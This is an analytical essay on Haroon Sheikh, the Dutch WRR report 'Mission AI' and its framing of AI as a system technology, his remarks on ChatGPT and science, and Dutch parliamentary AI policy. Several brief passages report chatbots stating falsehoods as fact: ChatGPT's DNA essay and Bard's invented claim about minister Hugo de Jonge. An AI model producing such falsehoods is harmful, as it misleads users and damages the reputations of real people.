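# Haroon Sheikh on ChatGPT and generative AI as a system technology

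## AI as a system technology: the analysis Sheikh brought to ChatGPT

Haroon Sheikh is a Dutch philosopher who studies how new technologies and international power relations affect each other. He holds an endowed chair in the strategic governance of global technologies at VU Amsterdam and has worked for the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) since October 2018. His university staff page also lists advisory work since 2024 for the International Scientific Report on AI Safety and for a Council of Europe committee on AI. A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Sheikh had helped write an analysis for the Dutch government of how artificial intelligence enters a society.

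The WRR is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that cut across ministries. According to the WRR's *Artificial Intelligence* page, many studies of AI already existed, but the government wanted an overarching, multidisciplinary one. The cabinet therefore asked the council for advice on "AI and public values". The council's answer, *Opgave ai* by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021), went to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021. Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers were the two project coordinators, and Corien Prins, a law professor, chaired the council. The advice was issued in the name of the full council, so individual sentences can't be attributed to Sheikh alone.

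An English edition, *Mission AI*, followed in 2023. Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers state in the preface that they adapted the text for foreign readers but did not update it. Its analysis therefore predates ChatGPT, although the book was published after ChatGPT's release.

### Three traits and a new name

The book's central claim is that AI belongs to a small class of "system technologies", along with the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. A system technology is used throughout the economy and society, keeps getting cheaper and more efficient, and leads to complementary innovation, meaning inventions and new ways of working in other fields that raise productivity generally. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these criteria in the early 1990s for what they called general purpose technologies.

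AI passed the first two tests fairly easily in 2021. The authors could point to uses in farming, factories, finance and medicine, and to years of growing computing power and research milestones. But they wrote that AI was "simply too young" for anyone to demonstrate complementary innovation conclusively, and they relied on productivity forecasts from consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC. In the final chapter, they drop this reservation and state that AI has all three traits. This is a gap in the argument, because a technology that spreads and improves but prompts little invention around it would be a widely used product, only weakly comparable to electricity.

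Sheikh and colleagues took their criteria from economics but chose "system technology" over the economists' term, "general purpose technology" (shortened to GPT, which is unrelated to the letters in ChatGPT). They explain that most of the economic literature tries to measure effects on growth, whereas they care about qualitative changes in how a society works. They also wanted to avoid a long dispute over which inventions qualify; one count of the literature found twenty-eight. Above all, "general purpose" draws attention to versatility, and they wanted to emphasize that such a technology works only as part of a larger technical system and also changes the systems of the society around it. Electricity needs generators and cables, for example, and AI needs data and hardware. The changes in society come through a long process of adaptation, trial and negotiation.

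The drawback of this choice is that a theory of qualitative change, without firm start and end dates, is much harder to prove wrong than an economist's prediction of a productivity boom, which can be checked against statistics.

The authors find AI closer to electricity than to the engine, because people encounter it inside other products and researchers pursued it long before anyone saw its lucrative uses. But they don't treat it as a copy of any one predecessor. The more important difference they note is that AI can set other machines in motion without a person in between, which raises questions of control and liability. In an autonomous vehicle, for example, the control system, rather than a driver, determines when to brake.

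### What the car needed

In 1921 a sensible person could still favor horses over cars. The combustion engine had been around for a while and Henry Ford had shown that he could mass-produce cars, but cars had many defects and needed a reliable road network, which didn't exist yet. Horses could manage without one.

The car's chances improved in large part because of developments outside the car itself. Ford could rely on a steel industry and a large network of dealers and sellers of tyres, batteries and spare parts. US federal road acts of 1916 and 1921 helped create the roads. In discussions of AI, the philosopher Luciano Floridi popularised the word "enveloping" for this process of adapting a machine's surroundings until it performs well in them. The modern street, with its tarmac, parking spaces and crossings, is an envelope for the car, and pedestrians have had to adapt to it too.

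The Netherlands regulated the car slowly, introducing its first urban speed limit in 1957 and motorway limits only in 1974. It made seat belts compulsory in the front in 1975 and for other passengers in 1992, and began regular roadworthiness tests for all vehicles in 1982. Sheikh and colleagues argue that such rules made the car more popular because they made it safer and people trusted it more. That is plausible, though they offer no comparison with a country that didn't regulate the car. They also report a counterexample, the British Red Flag Acts of the nineteenth century, which made mechanical vehicles pointless to own by requiring a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each one. Their evidence therefore supports a more modest claim, that regulation and commercial success can go together.

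People in the early twentieth century expected the car to clean up cities by removing horse dung. It did, but it also brought its own pollution. It helped to produce motels, drive-in cinemas and the youth culture of the 1960s, which no one could have predicted from the engine alone. These effects depended on roads, laws, fuel supply and habits that people built over half a century. The authors therefore refuse to draw up a fixed list of the public values that AI will affect. They think it could affect any of them, in ways that depend on choices nobody has made yet.

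### The five tasks

The authors use histories like this one to derive five tasks that a society faces with any system technology. The tasks widen in scope from the technology itself to international relations, but they overlap in practice and do not form a sequence.

Demystification is the task of establishing what people are actually talking about. New technologies attract inflated hopes and fears, and both draw attention to the wrong problems. General Electric advertised its appliances in 1917 as "electric servants" that never complained. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, had earlier experimented on a dog to make his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current look deadly, and he campaigned for its use in the electric chair. For AI, Sheikh and his co-authors considered both the early promises of self-driving cars and the fear that a malevolent AI might take over the world unrealistic.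 The task depends on somebody being able to tell myth from fact at the time, which is difficult with a technology that keeps improving.

Contextualisation concerns how a technology will work in a particular setting. Barcode scanners appeared in the mid-1970s, but organisations along the whole production chain took another thirty years to make the changes needed for general use. Similarly, factories had to reorganise around power cables, and years passed before electricity brought the economy a net productivity gain. The authors apply this lesson to AI, pointing out that an algorithm can outperform doctors in the lab without replacing any in practice.

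Big companies and governments usually get a new technology first, so it initially tends to strengthen those who are already powerful. This is why the analysis includes the task of engagement, which concerns who should be involved. In October 1889 an electric current killed John Feeks, a Western Union employee, while he was working on cables in New York, and his body hung there for 45 minutes. The newspapers' outrage led to a major inquiry and eventually to more municipal control over the power companies. The authors also defend the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, arguing that they fought for workers' rights, slowed mechanisation and laid the foundations of the trade unions.

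Regulation involves deciding what rules a society needs, and timing makes this difficult. Lawmakers can most easily steer a technology early on, before they know enough about its effects. By the time they do, companies and habits have become dependent on it, which makes change harder. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The book's example is the internet, whose designers favoured openness and left security problems that would now be extremely hard to fix. The authors expect governments to begin with self-regulation and other flexible instruments, then move towards binding law as the technology becomes established and power concentrates in a few firms.

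Positioning concerns a country's economic and security relations with other countries. Sheikh and colleagues argue that no country has ever kept a system technology to itself, and that attempts to do so often backfire. They are answering governments, which like to describe a new technology as a race. As evidence, they cite American export restrictions on satellites, introduced out of fear of China, and note that the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the strict export law dates from 1999 and most of the fall came earlier. The steam engine is a better example. Britain largely developed it, but an American design by George Henry Corliss later dominated the British market.

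### Decades, without a forecast

This whole process is called embedding, the long mutual adjustment of a technology and the society around it. The authors expect it to be uneven and to take decades. They grant that inventions now spread around the world faster, but they see no reason why trust, training and new institutions should develop faster too. On this view, the optimists of 2021 correctly saw AI's potential but expected it to be realised too soon, and the sceptics were wrong to conclude from its real problems that little would come of it.

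Nobody can foresee where the process leads. Edison thought of his gramophone as an office dictation machine. Energy-saving bulbs increased electricity use because people began to light their gardens. The authors warn against extrapolating from the past in straight lines, which sounds odd in a book that argues from history throughout. They answer that the same tasks recur even though the outcomes differ. That seems fair, but the main cases are all inventions that did transform the world, so the book cannot show how often a promising technology fails. It does discuss nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but mostly as lessons about public resistance.

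Sheikh was making this argument well before the council advised the government. In November 2019 the magazine of the accounting firm KPMG published an interview with him, *Bestuurder, ken je beperkingen* ("Director, know your limits") by Leers (2019), in which he compared the digital transformation with the rise of the car industry. He said people had seen the car as a carriage without a horse, and now saw the self-driving car as a car without a driver. He objected to the advice that society should simply embrace digitalisation, and asked Leers to imagine that we had simply embraced the car. In the 1960s, he said, people in San Francisco walked around in gas masks because they thought that came with having cars. Society had instead introduced driving licences, traffic rules, speed limits and annual inspections, and he argued that digital technology needed to be regulated in the same way.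 He also cited Detroit's three dominant carmakers as a precedent for the big technology companies.

Most of the later tasks are recognisable in that conversation from two years earlier, although Sheikh was discussing digital technology in general rather than AI specifically. It is harder to tell how much of the method he brought to the council and how much he learned there, since he had already worked there for a year. He had come from Freedomlab, a think tank on technology and global power that he headed from 2015 to 2018, according to his WRR staff page. Freedomlab also supplied the council with a historical working paper on AI as a general purpose technology, which Sheikh and his colleagues cite repeatedly.

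### What would confirm the analysis, and what would not

The following test is an outside interpretation of what the argument made by Sheikh and the WRR implies, not a test that either of them proposed. It sets a standard for judging generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request.

Even if hundreds of millions of people start using a chatbot within months, that does not contradict the book, because the book distinguishes the spread of a technology from its embedding. Surprising effects also do little to test the book's theory, since a theory that predicts surprises will always get some.

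The third trait, which the authors could not demonstrate in 2021, would provide better support. If the analysis is right, inventions and new working methods should develop around generative AI, and the large gains should go to organisations that have rebuilt their work around it, some years after the technology itself became good. Organisations that merely bought a subscription should gain much less. The analysis also implies that governments will move from voluntary commitments to binding rules, and that power will concentrate in a few companies before the law catches up.

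Four observations would force a revision, in rising order of seriousness:

- Generative AI delivers most of its value straight out of the box, with little retraining or reorganisation. Contextualisation would then matter far less than it did for electricity.
- Professions, schools and public services complete their adjustment in a few years. The claim about decades would fail, even if the five tasks survived.
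- AI makes human work redundant on a massive scale. Sheikh and colleagues wrote that this expectation "appears unfounded", so here they took a position that events can refute.
- AI takes over the adjustment itself. Engineers, managers and lawmakers had to work out what to do with electricity, and the slowness of embedding is largely the slowness of people learning. If AI systems redesign the workflows and invent the complementary technologies on their own, the historical comparison loses the mechanism that made it informative.

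## What language models can do, and where the hype begins

*Mission AI* opens with lines from an article The Guardian published on 8 September 2020, whose narrator introduces itself as a thinking robot and asks whether the human reader is scared yet. The newspaper presented the article as the work of GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Both are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Sheikh and colleagues note that humans turned out to have written much of the article. They also say that humans wrote all of *Mission AI*, and they expect humans to keep writing advisory reports and most journalism.

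That last point is too strong. A page later, the same chapter lists the article among the AI news of 2020 and calls it an essay "written by GPT-3". According to the Guardian's note under the piece, its editors supplied the instructions and a short introduction, GPT-3 generated eight essays, and the editors cut and combined the best parts into one. So people chose the subject, the thesis and the final order, but most of the sentences came from the model.

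The expectation about advisory reports could mean that a model won't be able to write one, or that nobody will want a model's advice. The authors don't say which, and better models undermine only the first reading. The team behind the book interviewed more than 170 outside experts, and a council of named people took responsibility for the Dutch advice. A government may still want outside interviews and named people who are accountable, even when a model can draft every page.

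The chapter's list of news stories also shows why the authors made demystification the first of their five tasks. In 2017, stories spread that Facebook's AI programs had developed a language people couldn't understand, and Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. But the list also includes a case of people underestimating AI, a mistake that anyone trying to correct hype can make. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, people expected a computer to need another century to win at the more complex game of Go, but Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

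### Chicken nuggets and creativity

Sheikh spoke for himself, not for the council, in *Will computers replace scientists?*, an article in VU Amsterdam's independent magazine, Ad Valvas. The journalist, Visser, was already asking experts whether computers would write scientific papers when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the print version came out in early 2023. Sheikh may have spoken to her before or after the release, but his remarks concern the AI of that winter.

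Visser asked ChatGPT for a scientific essay on the significance of DNA for career choices. Within seconds she had a coherent text with an introduction and examples. According to one passage, employers could analyse candidates' DNA to find those with the best genetic makeup for a job. She complained that the program ignored every ethical objection and had produced a patchwork of known facts. But the essay also falsely claimed that doctors and scientists were already being selected by their DNA.

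Sheikh's explanation for texts like this one was that "AI holds up a mirror to us". His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists' work has become more and more standardised and measurable.
2. Computers can replicate standardised work more easily, and so they can now produce something that looks like a standard scientific article.
3. Science is about coming up with new theories, which takes creative thinking, and this is fundamentally different from analysing large amounts of data.
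4. We still don't really know how people come up with new ideas.

He concluded that computers would need "a big leap forward" before they could come up with theories, and that they were unlikely to replace scientists any time soon. He also admitted that creativity is very difficult to define.

He illustrated the first half with plant-based meat. People say it tastes almost the same as chicken nuggets, but they forget that the nuggets are so heavily processed that they hardly resemble real meat either. The imitation succeeds partly because the original had already become more like it. On this view, a machine can write a passable paper partly because science has become more standardised. Sheikh offered no evidence for this, at least in the published remarks, but anyone who has read a run of journal abstracts will find it believable.

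The second half is weaker. If nobody knows how people get new ideas, nobody knows how far computers are from having them, and the distance could be short. Engineers built AlphaGo without a theory of how a Go master's intuition works. The two halves are also in tension. Most scientists spend most of their time measuring, checking and applying things, and few ever propose a new theory. If that daily work is as standardised as Sheikh thought, computers could take over much of it without any creativity.

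### Objections from three other researchers

Visser put the same question to three other researchers, who all expected more from computers than Sheikh did. One was Lauren Waardenburg, who studies how organisations deal with computer systems and had been consulted by the WRR for its AI report. She rejected the contrast between thinking and analysing data. She said an argument "is really just a pattern between different data points", so a computer could in theory generate a hypothesis from data.

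Frank van Harmelen, a professor of knowledge representation at VU Amsterdam, went further. He said that computers are good at generating hypotheses but produce many bad ones along with the good. People still had to separate the two, but he saw no reason why computers couldn't learn to do this too, and do it better than people. Working with social psychologists, his group had built software that used a database of 2,500 completed experiments to suggest new ones, but many of the suggestions were unusable.

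This is the most serious challenge to Sheikh's argument, because it reduces creativity to two ordinary operations, producing many candidates and filtering them. If that is all creativity requires, computers can approach it through gradual improvement. But van Harmelen's example doesn't establish this, because a program that proposes the next experiment in social psychology still works within theories that people have supplied, and Sheikh was talking about the theories.

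Piek Vossen, a professor of computational lexicology, was the most optimistic. He thought in ten years we would be well on our way to computer-generated scientific papers. One of his students had handed in an essay that began with four computer-generated sentences, and he wouldn't have noticed if she hadn't told him. But like Sheikh, he doubted that a model understands what it writes. It can complete "The cat walks along" with a windowsill or a balcony because those words often follow in other texts, he said, but it has no idea what a cat is. He therefore thought a person would always have to review the result.

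None of the three expected scientists to disappear soon. Van Harmelen wanted to build an assistant that would collect literature, help with hypotheses and experiments, and perhaps write a first draft, but he said it could not replace scientists. He and Waardenburg also described obstacles unrelated to creativity. Van Harmelen said that every human gene appears under more than one name in the major databases. Waardenburg reported that American and European scans of the same kind of tumour differ, and that nobody knows exactly why. She saw a very large gap between what is technically possible and what organisations manage in practice. Her point is very close to what the WRR calls contextualisation, and it is a better reason to expect slow change than Sheikh's remarks on creativity.

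### AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because software can check a formal proof line by line. So mathematics already has the filter that Van Harmelen wanted to build for science in general.

AI seems to have radically changed the theoretical sciences, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *AI in de wetenschap 5* (2026) ("AI in science 5"), an October article based on conversations with ten mathematicians and physicists about their use of AI in research. The Rathenau Instituut is a Dutch institute that studies how science and technology affect society. The finding fits poorly with Sheikh's argument, which suggests that computers should matter least where the work is most theoretical.

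If a model proves a theorem that has defeated specialists for decades, the contrast between creative thinking and analysing data is a poor guide to what computers can do. Sheikh could answer that mathematics has the most standardised language of any science, so his mirror would lead us to expect success there. But then "standardised work" would include some very hard problems and no longer mark the limit he had in mind. Van Harmelen's account would explain such a success better, since mathematics has a reliable way of telling good candidates from bad.

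A new result is still different from a new theory. When a model proves a conjecture, people have already posed the question and defined the concepts. Ann Dooms, a mathematician quoted in Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Heeft de wereld nog wiskundigen nodig?* (2026) ("Does the world still need mathematicians?"), made a similar distinction in September 2026. She said AI can make connections within existing mathematics much faster, while the mathematician determines which new questions and structures are needed. This is probably the best remaining version of Sheikh's claim, but it describes how people use AI today and doesn't show whether a model could choose good questions. Proofs are also weak evidence about theories in physics or biology, which have to explain observations and survive experiments that no proof checker can run.

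Generative AI has not replaced scientists, and the debate in the Netherlands is about what role it should have in the future of science. *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* ("Deep division over generative AI in science"; Monterie, 2026) reports on another study by the Rathenau Instituut, which found experts sharply divided on this question. The study's researchers urged those involved to make choices together quickly.

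Some of Sheikh's statements have therefore held up better than others. He said that the AI of early 2023 could produce something resembling a paper but no "real, substantive and creative contribution to science". That was a fair description of ChatGPT, but it no longer fits mathematics as Dooms describes it, because finding connections faster than people can is more than imitating a paper. His statement that computers would first need a big leap is harder to judge, since he didn't say what would count as one. His prediction that scientists would keep their jobs for the time being has held so far. It is still an open question whether AI can propose an important new theory.

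Sheikh's diagnosis of science has held up best. The full title of the Rathenau Instituut's October article refers to how AI exposes vulnerabilities in the science system, which is close to what he meant by the mirror.

### The duck and the taxi

All four of Visser's experts brought up self-driving cars when she asked how long things would take. Sheikh said that ten years ago we thought we would have them in two years, "and now we still think it will take two more years". The cars performed fine in a controlled environment, but driving got more complex when a duck suddenly crossed the road.

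This was already becoming outdated. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It did the same in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The taxis drive on ordinary city streets, where dogs, cyclists and badly parked vans appear without warning, so self-driving cars no longer need a controlled environment in Sheikh's sense. But a taxi company chooses the districts it serves and maps them in advance. The early promises were about a car that would take its owner anywhere, which is a much harder problem.

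Sheikh's older comparison between the driverless car and the horseless carriage, from his 2019 interview with KPMG's magazine, is more useful. Waymo's passengers got a fleet that they summon by phone, run by a company that decides where it operates, rather than a driverless version of the family car. An argument about how a technology changes the arrangements around it fit this case better than one about what the technology couldn't yet do.

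### Beyond the hype

On 5 October 2023 Sheikh gave an evening lecture organised by the University of Twente (2023), which the Dutch engineers' association KIVI listed as *Artificial Intelligence - beyond the hype*. The organisers promised that he would debunk "hypes and sci-fi scenarios" and discuss how we can meaningfully integrate AI into our lives. The university's examples of the "wildest stories" in circulation were smart computers taking a quarter of our jobs and speculation about "self-aware" AI. It also asked how useful it was for experts, including Elon Musk, to call for six months of reflection.

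The organisers wrote that wording, so it isn't evidence of what Sheikh argued. It also combines three separate questions. The share of jobs that AI will take is an empirical forecast, and such forecasts often count the tasks a machine could do rather than the people who will lose their work. Self-awareness is a problem in the philosophy of mind, and a system could do great damage without it. The six months were a policy proposal, which someone could support even if they found talk of self-aware machines silly. The proposal was also stronger than "reflection" suggests. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, described the open letter of March 2023 as a call for a six-month ban on creating powerful AI.

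KIVI offered a recording of the evening, but neither the recording nor a report of the lecture has turned up. No statement by Sheikh himself on superintelligence, the proposed pause, mass unemployment or the risk of human extinction has turned up either, although he may well have made one in a newspaper or a broadcast. The closest substitute is the 2021 analysis, which he wrote with others before ChatGPT existed. It called mass redundancy unfounded and a malevolent AI takeover unrealistic.

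He clearly didn't think generative AI was all hype. In May 2023, five months before the lecture, he said in *The West will have to run to keep up with countries like China* (de Jong, 2023) that the disruptive impact of models like ChatGPT was "more evident than ever before". He later did advisory work for the International Scientific Report on AI Safety, which covers the possibility of people losing control of AI, among other risks. This suggests he takes the subject seriously, but we can't tell from it how likely he thinks a loss of control is.

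## Preparing society: what ChatGPT made urgent

On 12 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sheikh told de Jong that many of the questions the WRR had raised about control and coordination had "suddenly become very relevant". He said the Netherlands had to act now if it wanted to be well equipped in the long term.

Sheikh claimed that the council had asked the right questions and that the answers had become urgent. He didn't say that ChatGPT had changed his view of how a technology enters a society, or that the council should add a sixth task to its five. He was not a neutral judge, because he was one of the project's coordinators. He also gave no example of the disruption he saw.

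Most of his answer was a complaint about Dutch policy. He thought the government was busy responding to crises, and that politics was too fragmented and lacked courage. His complaint can be tested because he named the recommendations he had in mind, and ministers and members of parliament had argued about the same ones four months earlier.

### The cabinet's reply

The government had requested the advice in June 2018. In December 2021, the economic affairs minister forwarded the finished report to parliament and left the reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's length and complexity (Blok, 2021, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The reply, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), is dated 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

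Sheikh said it was all "progressing way too slowly". But the council had taken almost three and a half years to produce its advice, and the cabinet took eleven months to reply.

Four members of parliament debated the reply with two members of the government on 25 January 2023. The verbatim record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), supports part of Sheikh's complaint. Van Weerdenburg, of the radical-right opposition party PVV, called the reply eighteen pages of window dressing. She said the cabinet had met nearly every concrete recommendation with phrases like "it is on the agenda" or "we are working on it". She conceded that a new algorithm supervisor and a public algorithm register counted as action.

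Rajkowski, of the governing party VVD, was much milder. She had requested the debate in 2022, when members knew that AI would change society but not how fast. She could imagine that the reply no longer went far enough, but by the end she complimented the cabinet on how much it was doing. Dekker-Abdulaziz, of the governing party D66, finished her speech by reciting the five transitions the WRR had used as headings, from "image to understanding" through to "nation to network".

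The economic affairs minister, Adriaansens, said the cabinet embraced the report but had to carry out the recommendations in its own way. She listed substantial spending, including 230 million euros for AI knowledge, innovation and talent. She also admitted that the government had developed its policy while the council was still writing its report, and that the two might not have been connected well enough. In May Sheikh told de Jong that the government had "failed to embrace our recommendations". The two accounts are compatible, because the cabinet accepted the report's analysis but declined some of its recommendations.

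### Teaching the public about AI

Sheikh first mentioned the recommendation to make the population more AI-literate. In 2021 Prins and colleagues had proposed that the government begin with algorithm registers, in which public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. They thought a register would have real value only if it started a conversation with the people affected, and they wanted regular evaluations.

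The cabinet answered with 200 million euros a year for digital knowledge and skills, so that everyone could think critically about the pros and cons of AI. Van Weerdenburg objected that this was the existing budget for people who can't use a computer, relabelled as AI funding. Adriaansens replied that people need to know how a computer works before they can use AI. Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, said that four or five million people in the Netherlands could not fully take part in the digital world, but she agreed that demystifying AI would require much more than basic skills. She thereby conceded most of Van Weerdenburg's point, since people won't learn why a chatbot produces made-up facts from a course on applying for benefits online.

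Progress on the register was slow. In January 2023 Van Huffelen expected a legal duty to register algorithms to take effect in 2024 at the earliest. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), by June 2024 the ministries had agreed to have at least all their high-risk algorithms in the register in 2025. The Rathenau Instituut reports that the 2026 coalition agreement again aims to strengthen digital literacy.

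ChatGPT also exposed a weakness in the recommendation. A government register covers the algorithms that public bodies use on citizens, but most people encountered generative AI on their own initiative through a company's website, so they would have learned little about it from even a complete register.

Sheikh's own description of literacy also shifted in emphasis. In 2021 demystification meant correcting false ideas about AI. In the interview he wanted people who can "distinguish what is real from what is not" and are not easily fooled. He may have been thinking of AI-generated text and images, although he didn't say so. If so, literacy is a weaker remedy for this problem than it was for myths. On the day of the debate, Rajkowski had published a newspaper article written entirely by ChatGPT, to show that readers couldn't tell the difference. Someone who understands language models well may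 still be unable to tell. Labels could help, and the government expected the European AI Act to require them, but they depend on the maker's cooperation.

### Choosing where to be good

The second recommendation was to master AI in a few sectors instead of becoming "a jack of all trades". Sheikh gave agriculture and healthcare as examples. The WRR had called this choice an "AI identity", and the trade publication Computable mentioned logistics and agriculture as examples. The government would then examine what each sector lacked, such as data or networks, and could use its purchasing to support that sector.

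In the debate Adriaansens mostly described programmes for AI in general. This general approach was clearest a year after Sheikh's interview, when members of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA group asked the government which unique specialism the Netherlands had to offer. The government agreed that specialising was sensible, but then described a public-private coalition, seven regional hubs, 17 new research labs with 170 doctoral researchers, and planned innovation labs that would probably cover healthcare, energy, manufacturing and mobility. The list left out agriculture and did not clearly favour any sector. In the 2026 coalition agreement, AI and digitalisation together became one of four priorities for industrial policy. The agreement thus treated AI itself as a priority sector, although the council had asked the government to choose the sectors in which AI would be used.

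Sheikh's criticism therefore holds up here, but it is less certain that the recommendation was still right in 2023. In 2021 most AI systems were trained on suitable data to do one task, so a country could build up a lead in greenhouses or hospital scans. A large language model is first trained for general use, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks fairly cheaply, so a general model from abroad might overtake a specialised Dutch system. But it would still need local data and people who know how a greenhouse works, and the council expected most of the effort to go there anyway.

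### Who coordinates

In the English text of the interview, Sheikh says the council had recommended "improving control of digital records". This is probably a mistranslation, because the Dutch word *dossiers* can mean files or policy areas, and the council had asked for better coordination of policy. Its final recommendation was an AI coordination centre, backed by a group of ministers. In slides for parliament's digital affairs committee, Prins and colleagues said such a centre would bring government bodies into contact, collect expertise, help ministries make policy and put new developments on the political agenda. They suggested it could also publish an annual "State of AI in the Netherlands".

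The cabinet refused. Adriaansens said it had already strengthened coordination in three ways, through a committee of senior officials, an AI coalition with some 500 member organisations and a new directorate for algorithms at the data protection authority. Van Huffelen said the directorate would get 1 million euros in 2023 and 3.6 million in 2024. Van Weerdenburg called the result a patchwork. She wanted one independent place where anyone could go, and didn't think talks between officials could replace it.

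The government could have made a better argument by pointing out that Prins and colleagues themselves wrote that AI is too broad for a group of experts, or for officials from one or a few ministries, to steer. No country ever had a single centre for electricity in all its uses. The council could reply that its centre would connect the ministries without taking over their work, but its success would then depend on ministries listening to it, which its formal position would not guarantee.

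In March 2023, *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023) put the council's case for the centre to the whole chamber. By June 2024 the government was planning an AI advisory council but was still working out that body's powers. The coalition agreement of 2026 promises a Dutch Digital Service, modelled on Estonia. It is meant to make the government's own digital services reliable and efficient, so it meets a different need from the one the WRR described.

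Sheikh also praised parliament for setting up its first permanent committee on digital affairs. This was progress, but it didn't result from the report, which came out in November 2021, after the committee was set up that spring. Sheikh may have had some earlier influence, since he and Schrijvers appeared before a temporary committee on the digital future in September 2019, according to the Tweede Kamer. The Senate later set up its own standing committee on digitalisation, which was active in May 2025, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025).

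### After ChatGPT

The government published a vision on generative AI on 18 January 2024, fourteen months after ChatGPT appeared. This was fairly quick for a government-wide document, and it fits Sheikh's remark that Dutch politics responds mainly to crises.

When members questioned the vision, the government gave a reasonable defence. It relied on the AI Act for binding rules, because companies sell the same models throughout Europe. It had put 13.5 million euros into GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model, and public bodies were running pilots and sharing what they learned. It also admitted that no existing technique could fully stop models from presenting falsehoods as fact. GroenLinks-PvdA complained that the vision listed opportunities and risks at length without choosing between them.

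The interior ministry had meanwhile asked for outside advice. In the resulting report, *Generatieve AI* (2023), the Rathenau Instituut concluded that the technology enlarges existing risks and introduces new ones. Discrimination is an older risk. In the January debate Dekker-Abdulaziz mentioned a student who couldn't take an online exam during the pandemic because the camera didn't recognise her, owing to her skin colour. Bouchallikh, of GroenLinks, raised the use of ethnicity in the government's risk models. Neither case involved a chatbot. Privacy violations and the power of a few technology companies also predate ChatGPT, though a model trained on much of the internet makes both worse.

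Other risks look new. At its Dutch launch, Google's chatbot Bard generated a false claim that Hugo de Jonge, a Christian Democrat minister, was in the running to lead the VVD, a rival party. A search engine can pass on a falsehood that somebody wrote, but Bard produced this one itself. The institute also described a person who had made a chatbot that imitated a dead partner, and asked whether people might unlearn ordinary manners by talking to machines. A coordination centre can do little about these risks because they arise in private, between one person and a program.

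Van Huffelen had said in January 2023 that ChatGPT was not the algorithm that worried her most, because people could see it in use and roughly knew how it worked, whereas social media platforms chose what people saw in ways nobody could follow. She was right that a visible tool is easier to discuss, but the Rathenau Instituut pointed out that even the developers of generative AI only partly understand how their systems work. It thought that existing and planned policy might well be inadequate, and its first proposal was to make it possible to take harmful applications off the market. It also wanted a public debate about whether generative AI is desirable, which goes beyond embedding because embedding assumes that the technology will stay.

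### Use in months, embedding in decades

ChatGPT's rapid spread is the hardest fact to reconcile with the council's analysis. The Rathenau Instituut noted in 2023 that millions of people worldwide were using it soon after its launch. By contrast, electricity took decades to reach most homes.

The usual answer is that institutions adjust much later than users do, so wide use of a technology does not mean it is embedded. Chatbots could spread so fast because people already had phones and internet connections and could give instructions in ordinary language. In a sense, the computer's long embedding made this fast spread possible.

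Pupils could have ChatGPT write their essays the week it came out, and Van Huffelen admitted that she would probably have done the same as a child. An essay written this way didn't show the teacher what the pupil could do. Schools could move writing into the classroom, examine pupils orally, or allow the chatbot and mark something else. Each option requires lesson time and teacher retraining, and some also require new exam rules.

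In January 2023 the national curriculum contained no digital literacy, and Adriaansens said the government was considering whether it should. She also pointed to a national education lab for AI, which was meant to make AI work in primary and secondary classrooms. The lab had 80 million euros, and its partners were a university, schools and education bodies. In written answers about AI in schools, published by the Tweede Kamer in the same parliamentary year, the government promised to look at what else was needed where existing measures fell short. Seventeen months after the debate, the government still described the lab as having been started. A child who entered a six-year secondary school in September 2022 was in the first term when ChatGPT came out and will leave in 2028.

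Outside education, the obstacle is often fear of blame. Rajkowski told the committee about a man who had built an AI tool to relieve the courts of simple cases. He had approval at every level, and privacy law allowed organisations to share data with him for testing. The organisations still refused because they feared being blamed if something went wrong. A better model would not have shortened this delay, though the account is a politician's anecdote.

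So the expectation of slow embedding still holds despite the chatbot's rapid spread, but the order of events has changed. Missing roads and power lines once slowed a technology's spread, which gave lawmakers and schools some time to adapt. ChatGPT reached the public before they had adapted. Prins and colleagues had urged the government to prepare for a society in which AI plays a large role, and schools now had to prepare while pupils were already using ChatGPT.

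Sheikh's complaint that the Dutch are moving "way too slowly" needs a standard of comparison, because if every system technology takes decades to embed, their slowness is partly normal. He could fairly answer that teachers and judges need years to learn, while a cabinet can choose three sectors or set up a coordination centre in months. His complaint is therefore stronger about such cabinet decisions than about the country's adjustment as a whole, which nobody could have expected to be far along in May 2023.

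AI agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of only answering, could change the pace again. In 2023 the Rathenau Instituut already described models linked to other programs that could book a flight or trade shares. An agent that does all of a clerk's work may require less reorganisation than a chatbot that helps with one step, though somebody must still answer for its mistakes. No published remarks by Sheikh on agents have been found, nor any after May 2023 on AI in schools, jobs or public services. He seems to have turned to the international side of the subject. In *De geopolitiek van digitalisering*, from June 2025, Sheikh (2025) divided the history of digitalisation into three successive phases: economic opportunity and political freedom, harm to society, and digital sovereignty.

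## Who controls the technology: concentrated power and European dependence

Digital sovereignty, the last of those three phases, means being able to make your own decisions about digital technology without a foreign government or company standing in the way. Sheikh and colleagues had already raised this concern in *Mission AI*. They wrote that private companies did most AI development, partly because governments had long left the digital world alone. They warned that a government that was slow to use AI would become more dependent on these companies, which would take over more of its tasks.

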